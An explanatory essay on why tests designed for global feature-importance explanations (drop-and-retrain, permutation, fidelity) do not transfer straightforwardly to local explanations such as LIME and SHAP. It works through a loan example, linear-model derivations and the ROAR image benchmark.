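# Why tests built for global explanations do not carry over to local explanations of black-box models

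## Global explanations, local explanations and what it takes to test them

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to give people reasons for what trained models do. Much of it concerns black-box models, whose outputs a user can query but whose workings nobody can read off directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for a person to follow or because a company keeps the function secret. Deep neural networks are usually black boxes for the first reason.

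Researchers have built dozens of methods for explaining black-box models, and they need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. The earliest tests suited explanations of a whole model. Many newer methods explain one output at a time, and the older tests may not work on them.

### One loan model, three applicants

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses an invented example in which a lender's model predicts whether an applicant will default. Each application is a row in a table (an instance), and each column is a feature. There are four features: length of credit history, utilisation (how much of the available credit the person is using), delinquency (missed payments) and inquiries (recent requests by lenders to see the file). The model outputs the log-odds of default, so a higher value is worse for the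 applicant. Missed payments add 3 and many inquiries add 2.5. A short history and high utilisation together add 4, but either one alone adds nothing.

An importance score is a number for how much a feature contributed to the model's output. Shanklin and colleagues calculate these scores with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result. The calculation starts from a reference applicant with none of the four problems and switches the features one at a time to the real applicant's values. A feature's score is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over every possible order of switching. Short history and high utilisation get 2 each, because whichever is switched later adds the whole 4, and each is switched later in half of the orders. Here is the same model applied to three applicants.

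| | Credit history | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A: all four problems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Applicant B: short history, high utilisation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Applicant C: short history, missed payments | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of the three | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

The bottom row is a global explanation, a single description of the model meant to hold for all instances. Each of the other rows is a local explanation, which describes why the model gave its output for one instance. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction. A global explanation can also be a set of rules or a decision tree that imitates the whole model, rather than a list of scores. Averaging local scores is one way to make a global list. Another is to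 measure how much worse the model performs over a dataset without each feature, which is a different quantity and can give a different ranking.

Delinquency is first on the global list, but it was not a reason for rejecting applicant B, who has never missed a payment. A lender that sent everyone the global list would be giving B a false reason. United States law requires lenders who turn an applicant down to state the "principal reasons", and under the official interpretation of the rule, those reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley scores to choose the reasons, much as in the table.

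LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is one of two local explanation methods that appear often in this literature. It explains a single prediction with a short list of features, each weighted for or against that prediction. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The weights come from a small linear model that LIME fits to the black-box model's outputs on altered copies of the instance.

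*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which returns a base value, the output to expect before any feature is known, and one signed contribution per feature. These add up exactly to the model's output for the instance being explained. LIME's weights are not guaranteed to add up this way, because LIME's designers chose some of its settings by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee point out that those settings can make the total differ from the output.

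The small linear model inside LIME is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the black-box model. A surrogate can be local, imitating the black-box model near one instance, or global, imitating it everywhere. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that imitating the model well near one instance does not imply imitating it well everywhere, because features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa.

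### Fidelity and faithfulness

The most obvious test of a surrogate is fidelity, the agreement between its outputs and the black-box model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. If a rule set matches the lender's model on 90 of 100 applications, its fidelity on those applications is 90%. For methods that build a surrogate, Bodria and colleagues describe a common version that measures fidelity on the inputs used to train the surrogate.

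An explanation is faithful if it names what the model actually used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The worst case they describe is a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a risk score for the model's reasoning.

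Rudin gives the standard example of high fidelity without faithfulness. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Both features correlate with race in American data, so a surrogate that predicts re-arrest from race alone could match the model fairly well, yet explain its predictions by a feature it doesn't use. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American parole and bail decisions, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may well not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history.

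Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires an extra assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg state explicitly and much of the field makes silently: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Rudin's example violates this assumption, but how badly depends on the inputs. The race rule agrees with the model only while race, age and record are correlated as they are in the data. Changing only the race entry in a file flips the rule's prediction but not the model's. A fidelity score therefore means little without the set of inputs used to measure it, and a surrogate that passes on ordinary records may fail on edited ones.

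The use of "fidelity" and "faithfulness" varies across the literature. Ribeiro and colleagues use them more or less interchangeably. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 sources on the evaluation of explanations, use "fidelity" for the requirement that an explanation reflect the model's true reasoning, which is faithfulness in the sense above.

### Why nobody has the right answers

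Testing a predictive model is simple in principle. Hold back some cases with known outcomes, and count the errors. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, write out what the same procedure would need for explanations. An explanation method Φ takes an instance x, a model f and its output ŷ, and returns an explanation:

ê = Φ(x, f, ŷ; λ)

where λ stands for the method's settings. The error is the gap between ê and the true explanation e. For a black-box model there is no e. Researchers therefore fall back on an indirect score,

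q̂ = Ψ(Φ, x, f, ŷ; τ)

where Ψ is some test of quality with settings τ of its own. But if nobody can check ê, nobody can check q̂ either, and Hedström and colleagues call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. What remains possible is to check whether a test is consistent: whether it holds steady under trivial changes and reacts to drastic ones. That is worth knowing, but a consistent test can still measure the wrong thing. In their own illustration, with an image classifier for handwritten digits, one explanation method came first or last of three depending on which measure of faithfulness they used.

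Rahnama (2023) argues in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that local explanations would ideally be tested against true importance scores for each instance, but if we could extract those scores from the model, it would not be a black box and we would not need local explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar argument about human judges, who would not need an explanation if they understood the model well enough to grade it. Rudin goes further and argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, which would make the original unnecessary.

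The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the loan case shows a second difficulty that access to the model would not solve. The lender's formula is fully known here, yet that does not settle the true score of utilisation for applicant A. The Shapley rule gives 2, but reducing A's utilisation with nothing else changed lowers the output by 4. Shanklin and colleagues raise this as a practical objection to Shapley-based notices. A notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency (3) and inquiries (2.5). If the utilisation entry were a clerical error, A would have no prompt to check it, although correcting it would help more than fixing either of the listed problems.

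They also note that scoring each feature by the effect of changing it alone does not resolve the difficulty. If *either* of two problems triggers the same penalty and both are present, removing only one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero.

The 2 and the 4 are both calculated correctly, but the 2 measures a share of a joint effect and the 4 measures the effect of a single correction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such methods and conclude that none is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. Conflicts are common. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Obtaining a true local score therefore requires deciding what the score should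 mean, as well as seeing inside the model.

### The claim that the older tests do not carry over

Global explanations had two established tests, and Rahnama argues that neither transfers. The claim has two parts.

The first concerns retraining, which means training a new model from scratch on altered data. Testing a global list involves deleting a feature from the entire dataset, retraining, and measuring how much accuracy the new model loses. An accurate importance score should equal that loss. Rahnama regards this as imperfect but close to a controlled experiment. Local explanations can differ from one instance to the next, so no single feature is the right one to delete for all of them. In the loan table, testing applicant C's list would require removing the delinquency column, while testing applicant B's would require removing history or utilisation. Removing any one of these columns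 would therefore test one applicant's explanation but not the other's.

The second part concerns fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the black-box model. Researchers could use it to judge rules or trees extracted from the model, but Rahnama holds that it "cannot be directly applied" to local explanations, because the surrogate and the black-box model learn from different datasets with different labels. The lender's model learned from past loans and whether the borrowers repaid. A LIME surrogate for applicant B learns from artificial variants of B's application, labeled with the outputs of the lender's model.

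The paper contains some errors, such as saying that LIME's scores always add up to the output, but its two-part argument does not depend on them. Both parts still need testing, because each draws a conclusion that may be too strong from a fair observation. The first observation is that local lists of features differ between instances. This may rule out every test that removes features and retrains, or only the version that deletes the same column for all instances. The second is that local surrogates learn from other data, which may make a comparison of outputs invalid or may just change what the comparison measures.

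Dembinsky and colleagues take the opposite view on the general question. They do not sort tests into local and global, arguing that most can be adapted. One can record the change in a model's output for a single instance instead of accuracy over a dataset, or average local results to get a global figure. Their catalogue includes ten sources for tests that score feature importance using a retrained model, but the fact that people run such tests doesn't make the results meaningful. Whether a test survives adaptation depends on which of its conditions the adaptation breaks, so each test has to be assessed separately.

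### The blame problem

When a local explanation does badly on a test, either the explanation or the black-box model may be at fault. Rahnama calls this uncertainty the blame problem. The paper's conclusion adds human subjects as another possible cause in tests where people take part. It makes sense to include the test itself too, with its altered data and its assumptions about what a good explanation should achieve.

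When a tester resets applicant A's utilisation to the reference value, for example, the output falls by 4, but the explanation gave utilisation a score of 2. The test would count this difference as a large error, even though the method computed the 2 correctly by its own rule and the model followed its formula. The numbers differ because the tester compared the effect of one change with a share of a joint effect. With a real black-box model, the tester would see only the two numbers, not the formula.

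Sundararajan, Taly and Yan highlighted the problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), six years before Rahnama wrote that, to the author's knowledge, no earlier study had done so. They considered a popular test for image models, which scrambles the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score drops. They observed that the score may drop only because the scrambled image looks like nothing in the training data. No empirical test they could think of distinguished between artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the explanation method. They therefore based their design on axioms, formal properties that any explanation method ought to have, instead of on such tests.

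The model is to blame for an explanation's bad score only if the test relied on a false assumption about the model, such as that it had learned a particular rule. A wrong or foolish prediction does not by itself excuse the score because, as Jacovi and Goldberg insist, an explanation should account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. If the lender's model rejects applicants because of an irrelevant feature, an explanation that ranks that feature first is a good one. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a person faced with a surprising explanation cannot tell whether the explanation is faulty or the model is flawed. A reassuring explanation can also mislead, since a faulty method can produce a sensible-looking account of a flawed model.

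Rahnama finds the blame problem in every family of replacement tests except the comparison with scores read from a transparent model. The two older tests should be examined in the same way, by asking whether a bad score could be due to the explanation, the model under study, or something the test introduced, such as altered data, a second model or a human judge.

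## Dropping a feature and retraining, the test for global importance

The best-known version of the drop-and-retrain test comes from Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, who called it leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, a covariate being a feature. Split the rows into two halves. Train a model on the first half using every feature. Then delete one column, train a second model from scratch on the same rows with the same learning algorithm, and run both models on the second half, which played no part in training. The feature's drop score is

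drop score = average error without the feature − average error with it

If the lender's global list is right to rank delinquency first, deleting that column should raise the error most.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, print the subtraction in the reverse order, which would give useful features negative scores. But they describe the measure as an increase in error, and their theorem makes it positive.

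Lei and colleagues tried the test on an artificial problem with 200 rows and 500 features, of which only five affected the outcome. They used the lasso, a linear method that sets most coefficients to zero. It kept the five real features and twelve irrelevant ones. They then retrained without each of the 17 in turn. The estimated increase in error was well above zero for the five real features and around zero for the other twelve. This was an easy case because they had generated all the features independently of one another. Their margins of error treat the two trained models as fixed, so they account for chance variation in the held-back rows but not in training.

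The main practical drawback is that the test requires training one extra model per feature. *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for choosing features, still includes the test but notes that it requires a lot of computation for data with many columns.

### Shuffling a column instead

Permutation importance avoids the retraining. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. The tester keeps the trained model, shuffles one feature's values across the rows, and measures how much the error rises.

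But shuffling one column breaks its links with the others. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Nothing in the training data determined what the model should output for such rows, so it has to extrapolate, and the rise in error partly measures how it behaves on inputs that cannot occur.

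Hooker and Mentch show how shuffling misleads in a problem with two features, x₁ and x₂, correlated at 0.9, where only x₁ affects the outcome. The training points lie along a diagonal when x₁ is plotted against x₂, and shuffling x₂ moves many of them into the empty corners. A decision tree predicts by averaging the training rows that fall in the same compartment as the new point. In an empty corner, those rows come from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on where the tree happened to split. Moving x₂ therefore changes the forest's prediction, and the test attributes to x₂ an effect it doesn't have. Neural networks go wrong differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained networks on fresh samples of the same problem, the predictions varied much more from network to network in the corners than along the diagonal.

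Hooker and Mentch's main simulation has ten features with known coefficients. The first five have a coefficient of 1, and the rest have 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All ten features range from 0 to 1, so a larger coefficient means a larger effect. When the features were independent, permutation ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. Hooker and Mentch then correlated only x₁ and x₂, at 0.9. For forests and networks, permutation now ranked these two above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models kept the right order. The error therefore required both a flexible model and correlated features, which often occur together.

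Extrapolation is only part of the explanation for forests. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, had already found that forests favour correlated features during training. When a tree chooses its first split, it considers each feature alone, so a feature that is merely correlated with a real cause looks almost as good as the cause. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, reran the same design and found that one feature with a coefficient of zero had a correlation of about 0.79 with the outcome, entirely through the features it was correlated with.

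A forest that splits on that feature does use it, so some of the apparent error in the feature's permutation score accurately describes a model that has learned something other than the formula behind the data. Nicodemus and colleagues say that whether to call the extra importance a bias depends on the application. In genetics, a marker close to the causal variant can help researchers find that variant, even if the marker itself has no effect.

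### Staying close to the data

Hooker and Mentch recommend either retraining or shuffling more carefully. The retraining options include the drop score and permute-and-relearn, which shuffles a feature's column in the training data and then trains a new model on it. The shuffled column is useless but still present, so the original and retrained models have the same number of inputs, and the tester can evaluate both on real rows.

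Conditional importance keeps the old model but replaces each value of a feature with one that is plausible given the rest of the row. For example, only women's rows could be given the value "pregnant". Strobl and colleagues explain conditional importance with hospital data. Hospitals with more surgical complications also have more deaths, but the link disappears among patients who were equally ill. Once severity of illness is known, the complication rate adds little to a prediction of mortality, so its conditional importance should be low.

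In the ten-feature simulation, these measures ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation, and all of them lowered the importance of x₁ and x₂ when the two were correlated. Hooker and Mentch also compared permutation with permute-and-relearn on real hourly bicycle rental data, using a random forest with 14 features. Temperature looked important under permutation but quite unimportant after retraining, so the other features must supply most of the same information. An analyst who used permutation to shorten the list of features might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which ranked higher after retraining.

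Conditional importance requires someone to work out which values are plausible. Strobl and colleagues used the forest's own splits to group similar rows and shuffled values within the groups. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) added a threshold that controls how strictly the measure conditions on the other features, so the result depends partly on that setting.

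Borgonovo and colleagues propose three newer ways to avoid impossible rows:

- Convert each feature to a bell-shaped scale, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert back.
- Make the same conversion, but replace the feature with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that preserves the correlations.
- Cut the feature's range into short intervals and move each row only between the two ends of its own interval. This comes from accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which chart a feature's effect in small steps.

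They tested these methods on the same ten features. The correct conditional score for x₁ and x₂ falls from 0.1667 when the two are independent to 0.0332 when their correlation is 0.9. The first two methods came close to the correct scores for linear models and neural networks, with more scatter for forests. The two indices based on ALE plots did not come close. One was far off in both size and ranking, and the other scored x₁ and x₂ as if they were uncorrelated.

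Unlike Hooker and Mentch, they found that plain permutation inflated the scores of the two features only for the random forest. Their neural networks fitted the data almost perfectly, and x₁ and x₂ scored about the same as in the independent case. The harm from extrapolation evidently varies with the network, and it can be severe even in models that seem to predict well. On the Boston Housing data, a linear regression with interaction terms explained 92% of the variation in test prices, yet its permutation score for a zoning feature was about 220. The first restricted method cut that score to 0.72, but the knockoffs cut it only to 54. In the SHAP calculation for a house with a value of 8.8, compared with an average of 22.5, the same model predicted about −1,000 for one altered input.

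In the ten-feature test, the linear model's permutation scores for x₁ and x₂ stayed near 0.1667, while the conditional value was 0.0332. Extrapolation cannot explain this fivefold gap, because a linear model with the right coefficients extrapolates perfectly when the true formula is linear, so the two methods must measure different things.

### What the drop score equals in a linear model

A case with two features is enough to show the difference. Let the outcome be

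y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise

where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best linear guess at x₁ from x₂ is 0.9x₂. Call the remainder r, so that x₁ = 0.9x₂ + r. The variance of r is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Substituting for x₁ gives

y = (β₂ + 0.9β₁)x₂ + β₁r + noise

A model retrained without x₁ can still learn the new coefficient of x₂, which recovers most of what x₁ contributed. It misses only β₁r, so its average squared error is higher by 0.19β₁². If the features were uncorrelated, the error would be higher by the full β₁².

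Hooker and Mentch prove the general version for linear models fitted by least squares, where each feature depends linearly on the others. Per row, and apart from a small estimation error,

drop score = (coefficient)² × (variance of the feature that the other features cannot predict)

They also show that the permutation score is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's *whole* variance, regardless of how the feature correlates with the others. The next table applies these formulas to the two-feature case with both coefficients equal to 1. The last column gives the extra error from deleting both features together.

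| Correlation | Drop x₁ | Permute x₁ | Drop both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 2 | 3.98 |

At a correlation of 0.9, each feature looks nearly dispensable, with a score of only 0.19, but the score for removing both is ten times the sum of their separate scores. An analyst who deleted both columns because of their low scores would make the model much worse. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle features in pairs and retrain, because no score for a single feature shows the effect of losing both. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measures, calls the version for whole sets of features leave-one-group-out.

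Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, reach a similar result for any number of equally correlated features. Part of their derivation relies on a conjecture about how the remaining coefficients change to make up for the dropped feature's coefficient, but the conjecture closely matched their simulations. Random forests followed the same trends less exactly. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler describe permutation as a measure of "predictive sensitivity" and the drop score as a measure of "model necessity", and they decline to say which is better.

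### A correct coefficient can fail the test

Rahnama's standard for a global explanation was that a feature's importance score should equal the accuracy lost by dropping the feature. In the example above, the true coefficient of x₁ is 1, and a linear model that has learned it gives x₁ exactly that weight, but the drop score is 0.19. By this standard the coefficient is a bad explanation, even though the model is right and the coefficient describes it perfectly. The blame problem is therefore already present in the older test for global explanations.

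The drop score measures the extra accuracy that a column provides when all the other columns are available. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) distinguishes this quantity from several others that are also called importance. In one of its examples, the outcome is the product of two independent features, z and w, plus noise, and the dataset also contains q, an imperfect copy of z. None of the three predicts the outcome on its own. If q and z are correlated at 0.9, the ideal drop scores are 0.19 for z, 1 for w and 0 for q. Although z and w play the same role in the formula, z scores about a fifth as much as w because the dataset also contains q. A Shapley score can give q some credit because q helps to predict the outcome when w is available and z is not, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do not count that as an error.

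They recommend the drop score for decisions about collecting data, and it suits a lender deciding whether to keep paying for a credit-bureau field. Other writers want a measure that does not give a feature a lower score because it has a near-copy. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) reports that most drop-based scores "underestimate" correlated features, except a version that adjusts for the correlation. Whether 0.19 is an underestimate depends on whether one wanted to know the coefficient or how much worse the retrained model performs without the column.

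The drop score is less suitable for explaining a model that already exists. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that it compares two models and so does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature. They call this quantity "algorithm reliance", since the two models share a learning algorithm. Suppose that two columns in the lender's file are near-duplicates and that training happened to put all the weight on the first. An explanation that names the first column is faithful. Retraining without that column will shift the weight to the second, with hardly any loss of accuracy. The faithful explanation then fails the test because a different model can predict almost as well without the column.

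Retraining also requires the training data and the learning algorithm, which outsiders seldom have. Fisher and colleagues had neither for COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool, so they studied a class of models that predicted its scores well and calculated the least and the most that any of them relied on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This conclusion holds only if at least one model in the class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, and nobody outside the company can check that.

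Even with full access, the score depends on the learner. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran simulations with known formulas and scored how well the top-ranked features matched those in the formula, with 1 as a perfect match. When features mattered only in combination, rankings from dropping features averaged about 0.8 with the stronger learners and 0.37 with elastic net, a linear method that cannot represent such combinations. The procedure was the same throughout, so the low score was due to the model.

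The stronger learners included two tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that predict from a table of labelled examples without further training. "Retraining" them just means deleting the column from the examples. These models estimated the relative sizes of the true drop scores better than boosted trees, the usual choice for such data, although the trees were better at picking out the right features in one difficult setting. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned the trees once, on all the features, and kept those settings for every smaller model. The settings may not suit a model with fewer features, so part of a drop score can come from poor tuning.

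### What makes it a controlled experiment

Within those limits, the test is a good way to measure what a column adds. The two models use the same rows, labels and learning algorithm, but only one uses the column. If the tester also chooses suitable settings for each model and repeats the training often enough to average out random variation, the missing column is the only systematic reason for a difference in error.

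This works because the tester removes the column from every row. The second model trains and predicts on rows with the same columns, so the tester doesn't have to fill in values and create impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. Because the same column is missing from every row, its absence carries no information about any particular row. In ROAR, a later test that retrains on data where each row loses different features, the pattern of missing features may carry such information.

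The test also needs a single averaged outcome to compare with a single global score. Lei and colleagues calculate the change in error for individual rows, but they delete the same column from all of them. If losing a column adds 5 to the squared error for one applicant in a hundred and nothing for the rest, its drop score is only 0.05. That score is right for a global list but is a poor measure of how much the column matters for that one applicant.

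## Removing different features from each instance before retraining

Rahnama holds that the drop score cannot test local explanations because each instance can have its own list of features, so "dropping an entire set of features is not possible". A small artificial problem shows how far this is true. Every row has three features, s, x₁ and x₂. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other two, and s is a switch that decides which x sets the outcome:

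y = x₁ when s = 1, and y = x₂ when s = 0

A model trained on all three features can learn this rule and predict perfectly. Now delete the x₁ column and retrain. The new model is still right whenever s = 0, because x₂ gives the answer. When s = 1 it can only guess, and it gets half of those rows right, so its overall accuracy is 0.75. Deleting x₂ instead also gives 0.75. (So does deleting s, since x₁ and x₂ agree in half of the rows and the model has to guess in the rest.)

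Both x columns therefore have a drop score of 0.25 in accuracy, yet in every row one of them determines the outcome and the other is irrelevant. *DIWIFT* (2022) proposes a method for choosing influential features row by row and tries it on a larger problem of the same kind, where an eleventh feature determines which of two formulas produces the outcome.

### Reading the loss row by row

After a column is deleted from the whole table and the model is retrained, the change in error can still be measured row by row rather than averaged over the table. Suppose the model retrained without x₁ outputs a probability that y is 1, which is the correct 0 or 1 when s = 0 and 0.5 when s = 1. Its error, the distance between the probability and the outcome, is then 0 in every row with s = 0 and 0.5 in every row with s = 1. The original model's error is 0 in every row, so retraining without x₁ increases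 the error in exactly the rows where x₁ matters. Retraining without x₂ increases it in the other rows.

So "not possible" is too strong. Two extra models are enough to check the scores of x₁ and x₂ in every row, however many rows there are. Probabilities help, because if the retrained model output only a 0 or a 1, it would be right by luck in half of the rows with s = 1, and x₁ would look irrelevant in those rows.

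Lei and colleagues had already worked out a general version in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, the paper that named leave-one-covariate-out. For a row with features X and outcome Y, the increase in error from losing feature j is

Δⱼ(X, Y) = |Y − prediction without feature j| − |Y − prediction with all features|

For a new row, Y is still unknown, so Lei and colleagues use conformal prediction. This method takes the errors on other rows and puts a range around each prediction, wide enough to contain the outcome in, say, 90% of cases. They calculate Δⱼ for every outcome in the range, which gives an interval for Δⱼ in that row.

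Suppose the full model predicts 10, with a range of 8 to 12, and the model without the feature predicts 15. If the outcome is 8, removing the feature raises the error from 2 to 7. If the outcome is 12, the error rises from 2 to 3. The interval for Δⱼ runs from 1 to 5, so the feature helps in this row for any outcome in the range. If the second model had predicted 13, the interval would run from −1 to 3 and would not show whether the feature helps. The interval lies entirely above zero only if the two predictions differ by more than the width of the range, here 4, so the method will miss modest effects when outcomes are noisy.

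Lei and colleagues tried this on 1,000 artificial rows with six features. The first feature affected the outcome only when it was negative, the third only when it was positive, and the second across its whole range. The other three had no effect. Retraining once per feature recovered facts about particular rows. The intervals for the first three features rose above zero where each had a strong effect, and every interval for the other three included zero.

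The 90% guarantee covers all the features at once, but it is an average over rows. For some kinds of row, the intervals could be wrong more than 10% of the time, so Lei and colleagues recommend interpreting them only "loosely" as local statements. In the talk *LOCO*, Tibshirani (2018), one of the paper's authors, adds that the results depend on the learning algorithm and on how much data the tester holds back. In one example, with five relevant features out of 500, the lasso selected all five, while the random forest's list omitted two of them.

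### Where whole columns stop working

Reading the loss row by row does not solve the problem of duplicated features. If we add a copy of x₁ to the switch problem as a fourth column, deleting either one does not increase the loss, even in the rows where x₁ determines the outcome. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this "correlation distortion". They expect it to mislead users into thinking that the outcome doesn't depend on the feature.

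The proposed remedy is to divide the drop score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, the result is the feature's squared coefficient. If another feature is an exact duplicate, both numbers are zero, so the division is undefined.

*iLOCO* (2025) deletes features both singly and in pairs, then subtracts the pair's score from the sum of the two single scores. For x₁ and its duplicate, the result is 0 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and the negative sign indicates that the two features can replace each other. For x₁ and s in the original problem, it is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the positive sign indicates that the features work in combination. But 500 features make 124,750 pairs, and some features have more than one near-copy, so deleting a pair can still leave a copy behind.

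A complete account of one prediction would need a separate model for every subset of the features. A 2009 method called IME explained single predictions this way, and it is one of the 26 explanation methods that *Explaining by Removing* (2020) fits into one framework. The loan example's four features have 16 subsets, which is manageable, but 20 features have more than a million. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, as *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) points out, and hence 2^50,176 subsets. Even when there are few enough subsets to retrain on, *Explaining by Removing* notes that the predictions for the smaller subsets do not come from the original model.

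Images add a further difficulty because a pixel position has no fixed meaning. The delinquency column in the loan table means missed payments for every applicant, but the pixel at one position may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next. Deleting that position from every picture does not test any explanation's claim, and the neighbouring pixels would mostly make up for the loss anyway. *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (2023) makes the same point about averaging scores over images, which is of limited use when features change position. Grouping pixels into patches makes the explanation easier to follow, but patches that follow the outlines of objects differ between images, so there is still no common column to delete.

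With tabular data, a tester can average the local scores and go back to deleting columns. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does this with data on census income and credit card defaults. It averages each method's scores over the training rows, replaces the top-ranked columns with their average values in every row, and retrains. This keeps the experiment controlled, but it tests only the average. In the switch problem, a method that always chose the wrong column, x₂ when s = 1 and x₁ when s = 0, would have the same average scores as a perfect method. *AGOP-IxG* rightly calls the result a measure of the global ranking.

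### ROAR

The other option is to remove different features from each instance and then retrain. In the switch problem, this means replacing whichever x the explanation ranks higher in each row with 0.5, which carries no information about the missing bit. If the explanation is always right, the new model has only the switch and an irrelevant bit, so its accuracy is 0.5. If the explanation picks at random, accuracy is 0.75. If it is always wrong, accuracy is 1. Retraining once therefore separates good explanations from backwards ones, which the averaged ranking could not do.

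Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a test for image models. (The first author is Sara Hooker. Giles Hooker co-wrote the critique of permutation with Mentch.) They named it ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and it works as follows:

1. Train a model on the original images.
2. Use an explanation method to score every pixel of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
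3. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average red, green and blue values. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
4. Train a new model from scratch on each altered training set and measure its accuracy on the matching test set. Do this five times and average, because training varies from run to run.
5. Repeat with pixels chosen at random, and with pixels chosen by a simple edge detector that makes no use of the model.

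The better the explanation method, the further accuracy should fall, and any method worth using should beat the random choice.

Rahnama objects that the experiment is no longer controlled when different features are removed from each instance, because the result can depend on the fill value and on new correlations among the blanked features. The mask, which records which pixels were removed from an image, can also carry information, and in a bad case it reveals the label. In the switch problem, the mask cannot reveal the label because it depends only on s, and s alone does not predict y.

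ROAR was a very large experiment for its time. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on Food 101, Birdsnap and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images of many kinds of objects. Evaluating 18 scoring methods required 540 altered datasets and, with five training runs on each, about 2,700 trained networks.

Their reason for accepting this drawback is clearest in the random condition. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining but only to 63.53% with it. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the useful information, so most of the drop without retraining came from testing the network on images unlike those it was trained on.

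### What ROAR found

Three of the methods were in common use. The gradient method scores a pixel by how much a tiny change in it affects the output. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative signals as it works back through the network. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues based on axioms, adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ways of combining scores from 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad averages the scores, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

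They also ran the test in reverse, called keep-and-retrain, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest. A good method should then keep accuracy high. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after retraining with only a tenth of each image left.

| How the pixels were ranked | Lowest-ranked 10% left (ROAR) | Highest-ranked 10% left (keep-and-retrain) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
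| Edge detector | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradients | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
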